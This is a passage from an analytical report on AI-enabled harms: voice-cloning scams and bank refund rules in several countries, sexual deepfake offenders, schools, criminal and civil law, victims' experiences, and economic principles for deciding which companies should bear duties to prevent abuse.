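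These totals cover all such scams, including payments for goods that did not exist, and none gives a separate figure for scams that used AI. In City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026), UK Finance, the banks' trade body, said AI had made it easier to start in fraud and to imitate a victim's friends or family, but it gave no figure for cloned voices.

### Less fraud, or only more refunds?

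Frontier found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was 21 per cent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, after allowing for a regular summer peak. The share repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

| For every £100 that scammers took in 2023 | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taken by scammers | £100 | £79 |
| Repaid by payment firms | £54 | £51 |
| Left with victims | £46 | £28 |

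On these figures, the rule cut victims' unrecovered losses by about two-fifths, roughly half because scammers took less and half because firms repaid a larger share. Firms' total refunds hardly changed, but their spending on prevention and administration rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier's best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money in 2023 cut those rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23 per cent at most, and some not at all. Some of this would have happened anyway, since firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms had started with 25 to 40 times the rate of the best, too wide a gap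 for bad luck to explain. One firm outside the old voluntary code said that its expected refund bill had led to a review by the chief executive, new fraud-detection models and a system for holding risky payments. Its losses were about half its forecast.

The banks disagree. UK Finance said in response to the evaluation, "Only the banking sector reimburses victims, but this is not stopping fraud". Much of the disagreement comes from how each side dates scams. Frontier assigns a scam to the month it happened and counts only those reported within six months. UK Finance assigns it to the month the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take a year and a half to come forward, so many claims closed in 2025 concern money sent before the rule began.

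That explanation gets weaker with time. Old investment scams may account for part of the 22 per cent rise in early 2026, more than a year after the rule started, but they will not account for many more such rises. Frontier could not judge investment scams, and its figures end in September 2025. Its finding of a real fall is plausible for scams that people report quickly, which would include most family-emergency calls, but much less certain for the rest.

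Some scammers also moved to payments abroad, which the rule leaves out. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, more than half of the £73 million annual fall in domestic losses was cancelled out. Frontier's estimate of the yearly net benefit then drops from between £17 million and £29 million to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after crediting the rule with £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier argues that fraud would have grown without the rule, so the true benefit is larger. Australia gives reason to doubt this, because its National Anti-Scam Centre reported that scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024 without any refund rule.

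Impersonation scams fell by 16 per cent in number and 14 per cent in value in the first half of 2025, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance, which gave information campaigns part of the credit (FF News, 2025). Banks were also adding new checks and facing new liabilities during the campaigns, so the figures do not show how much the campaigns contributed.

### Do refunded customers take less care?

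There is little sign so far that people take fewer precautions when they expect compensation, a long-standing worry among insurers and an objection the British banks raised. Firms refused about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care over the 18 months, and the share was lowest in the last two quarters. But refusals are a poor measure of care. Firms told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was reckless, and one firm refused more than a quarter of its claims for lack of care while others refused none.

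A better reason for doubting the effect is that few people knew about the rule. In a January 2025 survey only 24 per cent had heard of it, and people can't become careless because of a refund they don't know about. This reason will weaken as the rule becomes better known, so the question is worth revisiting in a few years. Invented claims also seem rare. Firms rejected 0.2 per cent of claims as fraud by the customer, though some suspected more than they could prove.

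The objection also applies better to some scams than to others. A father who thinks his daughter is in danger isn't working out his chances of a refund, but someone buying concert tickets from a stranger might be. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as fake sales, although some of the increase came from scammers splitting one theft into several payments. The £100 deduction already deters this kind of carelessness, because a buyer who loses £80 may get nothing back. Firms outside the old voluntary code applied a deduction in 93 per cent of cases, and members in 53 per cent.

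The harm is also not only financial. In a survey that Frontier cites, 85 per cent of victims reported lasting effects, which can include shame and distrust of other people. A refund does not remove these effects, so even a fully insured customer has a reason to be careful.

### Who pays in Singapore and Australia

Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank or telephone company pays for a customer's loss only if it failed in a duty the framework sets. A bank must, for example, pause risky transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a customer's login on a new device, and a telephone company must filter texts that contain known malicious links. If the bank failed in one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company failed, it bears the loss instead. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss.

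This gives each firm a clear list of duties, and a firm that has carried them out knows it will not have to pay. But it covers only phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing login details and then moves the money. It does not cover victims who make the transfer themselves, as the father does.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 covers more of the firms a scam passes through. The first industries the government chose are banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms, including social networks, messaging services and search advertising. They must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and courts can fine serious offenders more than 50 million Australian dollars. The detailed duties apply to an industry only once ministers have formally designated it. Refunds are not automatic. A victim complains to the firm and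 then to an ombudsman, and has a claim if a firm's breach contributed to the loss.

| Where the father lives | Who bears the loss on a bank transfer he made himself |
|---|---|
| Britain | The two payment firms, apart from up to £100, if the transfer stayed in the country |
| Singapore | The father |
| Australia | The father, unless a bank, telephone company or platform broke its duty |
| United States | Usually the father, because federal law protects him only against transfers he did not authorise |

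The Australian approach comes closest to what British banks are asking for. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for Ofcom to put the strongest duties on the largest platforms. About two-thirds of British push payment cases begin online, but they account for only a little over 30 per cent of losses, so the average online case costs roughly a quarter as much as the average case that begins elsewhere. Duties on platforms would therefore cover most cases but a much smaller share of the losses. Covering phone calls, including those that use a cloned voice, would require duties on telephone companies as well.

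The PSR plans to consult on changes to its rule in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). Because it regulates payment firms, it cannot make a platform or a telephone company share the losses. None of the three countries' schemes charges the company that cloned the voice, and in many cases nobody would know which company that was.

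## The people who make abusive material, and what follows for them and their victims

A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice wants money, but the motive of the colleague who made the fake nude is less obvious. His motive affects what might have stopped him, because someone who wants to make his friends laugh may give up if they object, while someone who wants to ruin an ex-partner probably won't.

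### What offenders say about their motives

The best first-hand evidence comes from interviews that Flynn and three colleagues held with ten offenders and fifteen victims in Australia in June 2024. All ten offenders had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and seven had also shared real intimate images without consent. Eight of the offenders were men, and the offenders' average age was almost 37, so this behaviour is not limited to teenagers.

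Some offenders were curious about the tools. One described "a little God like buzz" at being able to make such a thing. Curiosity came up most among those over 35, who had grown up without anything similar. It took little effort to satisfy. One man searched on Google, chose a website and uploaded a picture.

Others wanted their friends' approval. One man made fake sexual images of his male friends for stag parties and put some of them on T-shirts. Another, who had once passed round real pictures of women as trophies, said his friends admired his deepfakes for the skill involved and that nobody told him not to send them.

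Revenge came up only when the victim was an ex-partner or had turned somebody down. One man put fake nudes of his ex-boyfriend on dating apps, and avoided using source photographs that could lead back to him. Another had been involved with a woman and sent deepfakes of her to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. He knew it would hurt her, and said he had felt "out of control" with anger.

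Four victims said that someone they had met online threatened to send fake nudes to their friends unless they paid. None of the ten offenders interviewed mentioned money, presumably because professional extortionists are unlikely to volunteer for research.

Most offenders played down the harm. In one online group, up to 20 people edited and circulated pictures from a woman's paid OnlyFans account. A couple of members objected, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. A school that tells girls not to post photographs risks teaching boys that girls who do are to blame for the abuse.

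A sample of ten people is too small to show how common each motive is. A recruitment company found them through its research database, and those willing to talk may have done less serious things than those who weren't. People who make pictures and never share them would be especially hard to find this way, so the sample doesn't show that nearly everyone who makes a deepfake shares it.

Flynn and colleagues published a second paper in October 2026, but it draws on the same interviews and so doesn't add to the sample. It shows how little some offenders thought beforehand. One called his behaviour "really impulsive", and another didn't think about it until he got home. Flynn and colleagues suggest showing warnings when someone makes or sends a picture. A messaging app or a mainstream image generator could add one, but a nudify service has no reason to discourage its customers from buying.

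### Pupils who target classmates

Ringrose and colleagues did not interview any pupil who had made a deepfake, so their study of English and Welsh schools describes young offenders only as teachers and other pupils saw them. In one school, three boys in the sixth form (ages 16 to 18) made a sexual video of a female student. The school struggled to establish who had made it and who had only passed it on. In another, a girl stopped attending after a deepfake of her circulated widely. Boys can be targets too. One girl in the study remembered a boy in her year whose face others had put on a naked woman's body.

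These incidents do not seem to be rare. In a survey that Ringrose and colleagues cite, about one in ten British teachers knew of pupils at their school who had made sexually explicit deepfake videos in the previous year. Aikey (2026) cites a survey in which 15 per cent of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. These figures measure awareness, and a whole year group can hear about one picture, so there could be far fewer offenders and victims.

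The evidence on pupils' motives is indirect. One girl thought boys at her school quoted misogynistic influencers because it was funny, without really believing them. This resembles the adults' accounts of making deepfakes to amuse their friends. But a thirteen-year-old may not know that the picture is illegal, and will probably be in class with the victim the next day.

Schools punish these pupils very differently. Alan, the principal who described deepfakes of teachers, has used suspensions and loss of free time, but has never permanently excluded anyone specifically for distributing deepfakes. He wants offenders to understand what they did. Another teacher, Miranda, said her school refers cases straight to the police and would permanently exclude a pupil who made a deepfake of a teacher. A third teacher, Caroline, had seen pupils expelled when the victim was a girl, but the same school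 only talked to boys who had photographed another boy in the toilets and threatened to share the picture.

A pupil in such a system can't predict what will happen. Harsher rules would make the penalty clearer, but Ringrose and colleagues cite research in which zero-tolerance policies led young people to report bullying less often. A girl who knows her complaint will get a popular classmate expelled may say nothing.

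### What the criminal law covers

In all three countries below, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent can be a crime. Their laws differ mostly in how they treat what happens before anyone shares it.

| Conduct | United States (federal law) | England and Wales | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | No general offence | An offence since February 2026 | Up to seven years in prison, even if the maker never meant to share it |
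| Requesting | No general offence | An offence since February 2026, even if nobody makes the picture | No offence of its own, but buying, keeping or watching one can bring up to three years |
| Sharing | Up to two years | Up to two years in the more serious cases | Up to seven years, and more for those who do it for profit |
| Threatening to share | Up to 18 months | Up to two years | At least one year |

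In the United States, the Take It Down Act covers sharing and threats to share. For an adult victim, prosecutors must also show that the person who shared the picture meant to cause harm or did cause it. Some states go further than federal law. If the colleague had kept the picture on his own phone, he would have committed a crime in London or Seoul but no federal crime in the United States.

All three countries have stricter laws for sexual images of children, and these laws also cover making and possessing the images. But American federal law on child abuse material applies to "sexually explicit conduct", and a plain nude of a fifteen-year-old does not always meet that definition. Someone who shares such an image to humiliate the child can still face up to three years in prison under the Take It Down Act.

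South Korea has the clearest police figures. Reported cases of sexual deepfakes rose from 180 in 2023 to 1,202 in 2024, and police caught 682 suspects that year. Of these, 548 were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. A national scandal over deepfakes of schoolgirls and female students broke in August 2024, prompting victims to come forward and police to investigate more actively, so offending may have risen much less than the reports did. American prosecutors have begun to bring cases under the Take It Down Act, and the English offence of making a deepfake is less than a year old. Neither the United States nor England seems to have an official national count of convictions for sexual deepfakes of adults.

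### Does punishment deter?

Punishment could deter people by being likely, quick or severe. Studies of other crimes have generally found that a higher chance of arrest deters people more than a longer sentence does. There is less evidence on the effect of quick punishment.

The chance of punishment for sexual deepfakes appears to be very low. None of the ten Australian offenders had faced any legal sanction. People awaiting trial don't usually volunteer for interviews, so this overstates how safe offenders are, but the victims' accounts also suggest that punishment is rare. Three of the fifteen victims had tried to report the abuse, and the police did nothing except advise one to change her phone number and another to delete the photograph. Charges are also rare in Britain when the intimate images are real. The charity Refuge found that only 4 per cent of the almost 14,000 offences that 24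 police forces recorded between January 2019 and July 2022 led to a charge or summons.

Suppose a fifth of victims go to the police, and police charge somebody in 4 per cent of those cases. An offender then has a one in 125 chance of being charged. If twice as many victims reported, the chance would double. Doubling the maximum sentence instead would leave it at one in 125, and few offenders would know about the change.

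The number of offenders also limits what prosecution can do. Around 8 per cent of the 6,109 people in an earlier survey of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, cited by Flynn, said they had made, shared or threatened to share digitally altered sexual images. That survey covered all kinds of editing and relied on self-reports. But if only 1 per cent of adults in England and Wales had done it, there would be about 480,000 offenders, more than five times as many people as the prisons hold.

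Police can see an unbelted driver from the roadside, but they can't see a deepfake that stays on its maker's phone, so they will mostly discover the crime when they search the phone for some other reason. Criminalising the making of deepfakes can still help once one has spread. The school that could not tell which boys had made the video and which had passed it on would have less to work out, because making and sharing it are both crimes.

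A fast response matters most for the impulsive offender. He may take two minutes to make a picture, while a prosecution can take a year or more. A refusal from the app or a friend who says "don't send that" reaches him while he is still deciding. Schools can also act within a day, which gives them an advantage over courts even when their sanctions are mild.

Harsher penalties can make punishment less certain. If a victim, teacher or police officer thinks the penalty is too harsh for a fourteen-year-old, they may deal with the matter quietly or not at all. In the example above, a penalty that halved the number of victims who report would also halve the offender's chance of facing a charge. Long sentences make more sense for someone who extorts money from dozens of people, though such offenders often live abroad.

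Fear of detection may also change how people offend without stopping them, as the man who avoided traceable photographs shows. No published study appears to isolate the effect of any of these laws. Forum posts rose after the US House passed the Take It Down Act, which is evidence against a large immediate effect, though better tools may explain some of the rise.

### A ten-minute exercise for possible offenders

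Psychologists at University College Cork have tried to change people's minds before they offend. Their *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* gives people three short stories to read. In the first, a friend makes a joke deepfake of two people in an intimate film scene, and they leave the group chat in distress. In the second, a man makes sexual deepfake videos of a woman he has a crush on and thinks this is harmless because he keeps them to himself. The third is about a celebrity. Participants respond to each story in at least 15 words, for example by apologising to one of the friends, and then rate their agreement with six common myths, including that deepfakes harm people only when somebody believes they are real.

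The exercise targets the myths because people who accept them are more likely to say they offend. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* tested the six questions on 1,080 people and found that accepting the myths correlated moderately with watching, sharing and making deepfakes, both past and intended. Some of that correlation could arise because people who have made a deepfake have a reason to believe it did no harm.

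*Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three experiments with 1,628 people, including groups with high rates of offending. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The exercise lowered belief in the myths and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or make sexual deepfakes. The effect on intentions to watch lasted at follow-ups between one week and one month later. University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) gives a total of more than 2,000 participants.

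These are good results for a ten-minute exercise, but they measure what people said they would do, and someone who has just written an apology to a humiliated friend knows which answer the researchers hope for. The effect that lasted was also on watching abusive material, while a woman whose colleague has her photo needs him not to make or share any. Even so, fewer viewers would mean less approval for the people who do.

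The stories fit some motives better than others. The joke in the group chat is close to what the man with the T-shirts did, and the second story addresses the belief that private use is harmless. None of them is about an angry ex-partner, who may want to cause exactly the distress that the exercise describes, and an extortionist already knows that the threat hurts.

According to University College Cork's *Our Intervention*, the team has tested the exercise on adults and university students and plans a trial in secondary schools. That trial would be more useful if it measured behaviour. Researchers could give the lesson to a randomly chosen half of a group of schools, then survey pupils in all of them anonymously a year later about whether they had made, received or appeared in a deepfake. Official complaints would be a poor measure, because a good lesson might encourage more victims to report.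 Some schools may refuse to take part. Caroline told Ringrose and colleagues that her school's leaders feared pupils would try the tools if teachers mentioned them.

### What victims live with

According to Flynn and colleagues, surveys of adults have found that between 1.8 and 14.1 per cent have been victims of sexual deepfakes. Surveys of young people differ even more. One found that 6 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 20 had been victims, while another found that 36.3 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them. The surveys used different methods, and the gap is too wide to settle on a figure between them.

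The fifteen Australian victims described anxiety, depression and shame, and one drank heavily afterwards. Their interviews don't measure how often deepfakes cause such effects, but they show how the harm continues. Several victims could not find out who had the picture. One said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". She left group chats and social media and became nervous in a room full of people. A threat can do similar damage even when no picture has appeared, because the victim keeps expecting one.

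Victims worried particularly about work. Somebody used one woman's photographs to set up a fake OnlyFans page, and one of her managers followed it. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side job. Another victim feared that an employer's background check would find the picture, because she could not imagine how to explain it in an interview. The woman in the portrait would have to explain hers to colleagues who had already seen it.

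An offender can also exploit the victim's need to prove that a picture is fake. One man sent his ex-partner deepfakes of herself and insisted that they were real and that nobody else would know the difference. Experiments that Flynn and colleagues cite give his second claim some support, because people may keep relying on a deepfake after being told it is fake.

People's reactions depend on who the victim is. In a study across Australia, Britain and the United States, people judged male victims to be less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than white or Asian women. A police officer or teacher who shares these assumptions may offer less help to victims who need just as much.

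Victims can get help, but they often have to put it together themselves. The Cork toolkit directs people to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which also supports victims of deepfakes, to StopNCII for blocking copies, and to an international directory of crisis lines. South Korea has a state-funded centre that combines removal requests with counselling and legal help, so victims don't have to explain the same picture to several organisations. It supported more than 10,000 people in 2024, a minority of them over synthetic images.

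Victims also need support in the places where they see the offender. Alan's school persuaded the girl who had withdrawn to come back, mainly by making sure her friends stood by her. Alan acknowledged how hard it is for victims to share a building with the people responsible. An employer could move the colleague to another office, and should not ask the woman to move instead. No controlled study seems to have tested which kinds of support help deepfake victims recover.

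### Suing the maker

US federal law has let people sue over real intimate images since 2022, but victims of deepfakes depend on state laws that vary widely. The DEFIANCE Act would give them a federal right to sue. The Senate passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not. The Senate passed the current version unanimously in January 2026. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that the bill was still stalled in the House on 17 November. Its supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns, according to Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

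Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a guide to where members of Congress stand, describes a bill that would let the person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly ignored whether there was. A label saying the picture is fake would not be a defence. A successful victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, without having to prove the size of the loss. Victims could sue under a pseudonym and would have ten years to do so from discovering the picture or turning 18, whichever came later.

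A victim has to know whom to sue. The court could order a platform or internet provider to hand over its information about an anonymous account, but as Aikey explains, that information may lead only to a public Wi-Fi network or a foreign address. The victim pays for this search without knowing whether it will produce a name. Aikey suggests that generators embed a code in each picture that a court could link to a user's account, or that companies verify the identity of people who use the most realistic tools. Either measure would help with mainstream products but not with open-weight models run on home computers, and would somewhat reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

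A named defendant may still have no money to pay a judgment. The judgment gives the victim only a right to collect, and she has to find wages, savings or property to collect from. American federal law generally lets ordinary creditors take no more than a quarter of take-home pay, and a few states largely forbid even that. Someone who takes home $600 a week could lose $150 of it, and at that rate paying $150,000 would take more than 19 years, not counting interest. Home insurance seldom covers deliberate harm. If the offender is a schoolboy, many states cap what his parents owe, often at a few thousand dollars.

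Before accepting a case, lawyers consider how much money they are likely to recover. Suppose that 40 per cent of victims who start a case can identify the maker, 80 per cent of those win, and the average winner collects $15,000. That averages $4,800 for each victim who starts a case. A lawyer who works for a third of the proceeds would earn $1,600 on average, far less than the work costs. The bill would let courts make the loser pay legal fees, but a maker who cannot pay damages could not pay those fees either.

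The woman in the portrait has a better chance of compensation than most victims, because she knows who made the picture and he has a salary. Even if he paid very little, a court could order him to delete his copies. If she won, she could also show a manager who doubted her a judgment that the picture was fake and that she never agreed to it.

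## Principles for deciding who should carry the duty

A man who uses an online service to make a fake nude of a female colleague is to blame for it, but punishing people like him may not be the best way to prevent more of these images. Police seldom catch such men, and courts can seldom make them pay damages. The service could stop him by refusing his request, even if nobody there wishes the woman any harm.

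Baker and Haddon describe a driver who fails to see a car coming from the right at a junction. People usually blame the driver, but structures near the corner may have blocked the view, and clearing them would protect later drivers. Haddon complained that most early injury researchers had looked only for the failings of the people involved. Similarly, a legislature can punish the person who makes a harmful fake and also require the service to refuse such requests. It is harder to decide which companies should have to prevent deliberate abuse by others, and how much they should spend on it.

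### Burden, probability and loss

American courts often weigh precautions with a formula from a shipping case. In January 1944, a row of six barges broke loose in New York Harbor moments after a tug's crew had checked the ropes. One barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

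In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner should take a precaution if B is less than P times L.

Suppose a small image service has a 20 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm in a year, and a $10,000 filter would remove the risk. The expected harm, P times L, is $20,000, so the service should buy the filter. If the filter only halved the risk, it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, which equals its cost, so the service would be no better or worse off on average for buying it.

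Hand did not quantify the barge's risk, but he stressed that the danger varies with place and time and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. Similarly, on the day users began asking Grok to undress strangers, xAI might have said it had not expected this, but it could hardly have said so after Grok had produced a hundred thousand such pictures.

The burden of prevention can include more than money. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", because an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. A woman who had to remove every picture of herself from public view would bear a heavy burden even if it cost her no money. The victim's loss is harder to estimate, since humiliation has no market price.

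### The cheapest cost avoider

Several parties could usually have helped prevent a fake nude. In a 1970 book, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way of choosing among such parties. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) summarise his aim as minimising the total of accident costs, prevention costs and the costs of running the system. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits the book with shifting lawyers' attention from whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm to what society should do about accidents in general.

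Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, recommend placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For synthetic media, a company that can block thousands of offenders with one filter may be able to prevent the harm much more cheaply than the law can by punishing offenders. Each offender could avoid the harm for free by not making the fake, but the state has to pay to find him, prove what he did and punish offenders often enough to deter others.

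Legislators often won't know who the cheapest avoider is. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed would put the duty on the party that can most easily correct a wrong choice by getting the right party to act. If legislators wrongly put the duty on a social network, it could refuse pictures from generators that had no filter, or pay for the filter itself. If they wrongly left the loss with the woman in the portrait, she would have to bargain with companies she had never heard of.

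The article *Optimal Deterrence and Accidents* recommends compulsion where prevention is certainly worthwhile. Where this is uncertain, it would give an incentive to whichever group is best suited to decide whether it is worthwhile. A service that exists to make fake nude images of strangers seems to belong in the first category, so a ban makes sense. It is much less clear how strict the filter on a general image model should be, and the developer knows more about that than a legislature does.

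### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this table are invented. The table compares three ways of dealing with abusive images over the same year, then recalculates the filter's result assuming that 60 per cent of the people it blocks succeed with another tool.

| Measure | Total cost | Result | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at the generator | $10,000 | 400 images prevented | $25 |
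| Matching by the platform | $100,000 | Spread of 200 images limited | $500 |
| One million people each spend $20 of effort on precautions | $20 million | 50 images prevented | $400,000 |
| The same filter, with 60% of blocked users switching | $10,000 | 160 images prevented | $62.50 |

Even after allowing for users who switch to other tools, the filter costs the least per image prevented, at one-eighth of the cost of matching. It would lose that lead only if more than 95 per cent of blocked users succeeded elsewhere. Even if the filter prevented only one image, it would cost $10,000 per image prevented, a fortieth of the figure for public precautions.

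But the filter no longer affects the most images. It prevents 160, because blocked users still make 240 with other tools, while matching limits the spread of 200. This strengthens the case for both measures, and Hand's test doesn't require a planner to stop at the cheapest. If each abusive image does $5,000 of harm and limiting its spread avoids half of that, matching prevents $2,500 of harm for every $500 it costs. Precautions by a million people would still fail the test by a wide margin.

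The two measures also overlap. Suppose people would make 1,000 abusive images if nobody did anything, and matching limits the spread of a fifth of whatever they make. The filter leaves 840 images, so matching limits the spread of 168 instead of 200, and its cost per image rises from $500 to about $595. Matching is still worth its cost in this example, but adding up the separate results would overstate the two measures' combined effect.

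The filter's price also leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing lawful pictures. If the filter wrongly refuses 20,000 requests, and each refusal costs the customer $3.50 in time or lost use, its full cost is $80,000, or $500 for each of the 160 images. It is then no cheaper than matching, before counting matching's own mistakes. A developer that reports only what its filter costs to run therefore leaves out what may be the largest cost.

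The 240 remaining images may do more harm than average, because people who switch tools are probably more determined than those who give up. The figure for public precautions is an average across a million people, most of whom nobody was going to target. If 1,000 people who had already received threats each spent $20, and this prevented five images in total, the cost would be $4,000 an image.

The biggest omission is consent. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish rights that others can acquire only by agreement, as with a house, from rights that others may override if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. Assigning each fake nude a dollar value treats a woman's control over her body's image as the second kind of right. The value is useful for deciding how much to spend on filters, but it does not entitle anyone to make the picture by paying $5,000.

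### When both sides should take care

Looking for a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) points out that this is a special case. More often, each party's care reduces the risk somewhat, and the aim is to minimize the total of the cost of both parties' care and the remaining expected loss.

For example, suppose the father who hears his daughter's cloned voice stands to lose $10,000 (the numbers are again invented). He can call her back, which takes effort worth $20, and his bank can check the payment for $40.

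| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of losing the money | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Father only | $20 | 4% | $400 | $420 |
| Bank only | $40 | 2% | $200 | $240 |
| Both | $60 | 0.5% | $50 | $110 |

The father's precaution costs less and the bank's prevents more loss, but the total cost of precautions and losses is lowest when both act. Shavell shows how liability rules affect whether they do. If the bank always pays, the father has no financial reason to check. If the bank pays only when it was careless, it will take care to avoid paying, and the father will take care because he bears any remaining loss. A rule that makes the bank pay unless the father was careless can also lead both to act, and some refund schemes for scams work roughly this way.

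These results depend on people knowing the risks and on courts knowing how much care is right. A father who has never heard of voice cloning won't respond to an incentive to guard against it. The argument also doesn't mean that every victim should take precautions. Once a generator has a good filter, a woman who takes down her portrait reduces the remaining risk very little and may lose clients, so it may be best for her to take no precautions.

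### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Liability gives people a reason to be careful only up to the amount they can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who would treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. Suppose the small image service described earlier also has $30,000. A year without the filter would cost society $20,000 on average, but would cost the service only 20 per cent of $30,000, or $6,000, so the service will not spend $10,000 to avoid that loss.

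Low chances of detection make the problem worse. Shavell notes that if wrongdoers often escape, courts can restore deterrence by raising damages for those who are caught. If victims can identify only one offender in twenty and each picture does $50,000 of harm, damages would have to be $1 million. An office worker could not pay that, so raising damages further would not add to the deterrent.

One remedy Shavell considers is to extend liability to someone who has money and some control over the wrongdoer, as the law sometimes does with employers and parents. This is the strongest economic argument for putting a duty on the companies that supply a nudify service, provided they can recognise the service and cut it off. Making a company pay when it has no control over the wrongdoer compensates the victim but does not prevent the harm.

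Compulsory insurance would make the image service pay, through its premiums, for the harm it is likely to cause. An insurer that could test the filter would charge far less for a service that had one. If the insurer could not tell whether a service had a working filter, a fully insured service would have even less reason to buy one. Safety rules avoid this problem because the service has to meet them before anyone is hurt, however little it owns, but the regulator has to know what to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, though prosecution and prison are expensive.

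### Blame, control, profit and fairness

Cost is not the only reasonable basis for a duty. Coleman argues that Calabresi could just as easily have started from wrongs or rights, since many events impose costs without wronging anyone. Coleman also finds Calabresi unclear on whether fairness is a goal of accident law or a limit on how the law may pursue its goals.

The case for starting with blame is strongest when the harm is deliberate. When two cars collide, both drivers usually had a right to be on the road, so it makes sense to ask which of them could have avoided the crash more cheaply. The colleague, however, had no right to make the picture. Even if women could keep their faces off the internet for a dollar each, they could fairly object to paying it because of what men like him might do. A pure cost test doesn't account for that objection. Blame is also a good reason to treat a nudify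 operator, who sells the abuse, more harshly than a general developer whose filter failed.

Blame is a poor guide to prevention because the most blameworthy people are often anonymous or abroad. Assigning duties by control gives them to someone who can act, and it avoids unfairly punishing a company for what it could not have stopped. But if duties depend only on the control a company has today, it can escape them by giving up control, for example by releasing a model that it can't recall. A fairer test includes the choices the company made while it still had control, such as what to train the model on and whether to release it.

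The argument from profit is that a business that benefits from a risky activity should also bear its costs, which it can spread among its customers. A loss of $500,000 could ruin a few victims but would add only five cents to the bills of ten million users. Bearing the costs also gives a company a reason to consider whether it should offer a product at all. Shavell shows that if companies pay only for carelessness, those that take proper care will do too much of a risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm that happens anyway.

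Suppose a photo-editing feature earns $30,000 a year, its filter costs $10,000, and the abuse that gets past the filter does $50,000 of harm. A company liable only for carelessness will buy the filter and keep the feature, which still earns it $20,000. Making the company pay for all the harm would turn that profit into a $30,000 loss, so it would redesign the feature or drop it. Unless customers value the feature far more than they pay for it, dropping it is the better result. But profit is a poor basis for duties on a volunteer who releases a free model, and many harmful tools earn their makers nothing.

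Of these principles, fairness to the people at risk most clearly protects the woman in the portrait, who bears a risk from the generator and gains nothing from it. Calabresi and Melamed argue that leaving a loss where it falls is a decision by the state, because the state then protects the injurer from having to pay, and that the choice of who starts with a right makes some people richer and others poorer. If women have to spend money or give up work to avoid fake nudes, they are poorer than they would be under a law that made the companies pay. Fairness doesn't settle which company should pay, so it has to be combined with the principle of cost or control.

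### Objections to duties on companies

A company that has to pay for abuse but earns little from each lawful picture may refuse far too many requests. Suppose it makes ten cents on a picture and owes $10,000 for each abusive one. It will refuse any request with more than a one in 100,000 chance of abuse. If the picture is worth five dollars to the customer, society would be better off if the company refused only requests with more than a one in 2,000 chance.

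Making companies pay only for carelessness reduces this problem, because a company that has met the standard owes nothing for the abuse that still gets through. But Shavell explains that when courts may misjudge a company's care, the company still has a reason to do more than is worthwhile to be safe. A written standard helps, particularly if it also limits how many lawful requests a company may refuse.

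How much a rule endangers speech also depends on the harm it targets. Few people have a lawful reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a strict rule against it would restrict little lawful speech. An invented speech by a politician may be a joke or a fraud, and a generator often can't distinguish the two when it receives the request. Political deception therefore gives less reason to put a duty on developers and more reason to act against people who publish the clip as genuine. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold companies accountable for harm caused by AI-generated text as well. That would affect far more ordinary speech than a rule about nude pictures.

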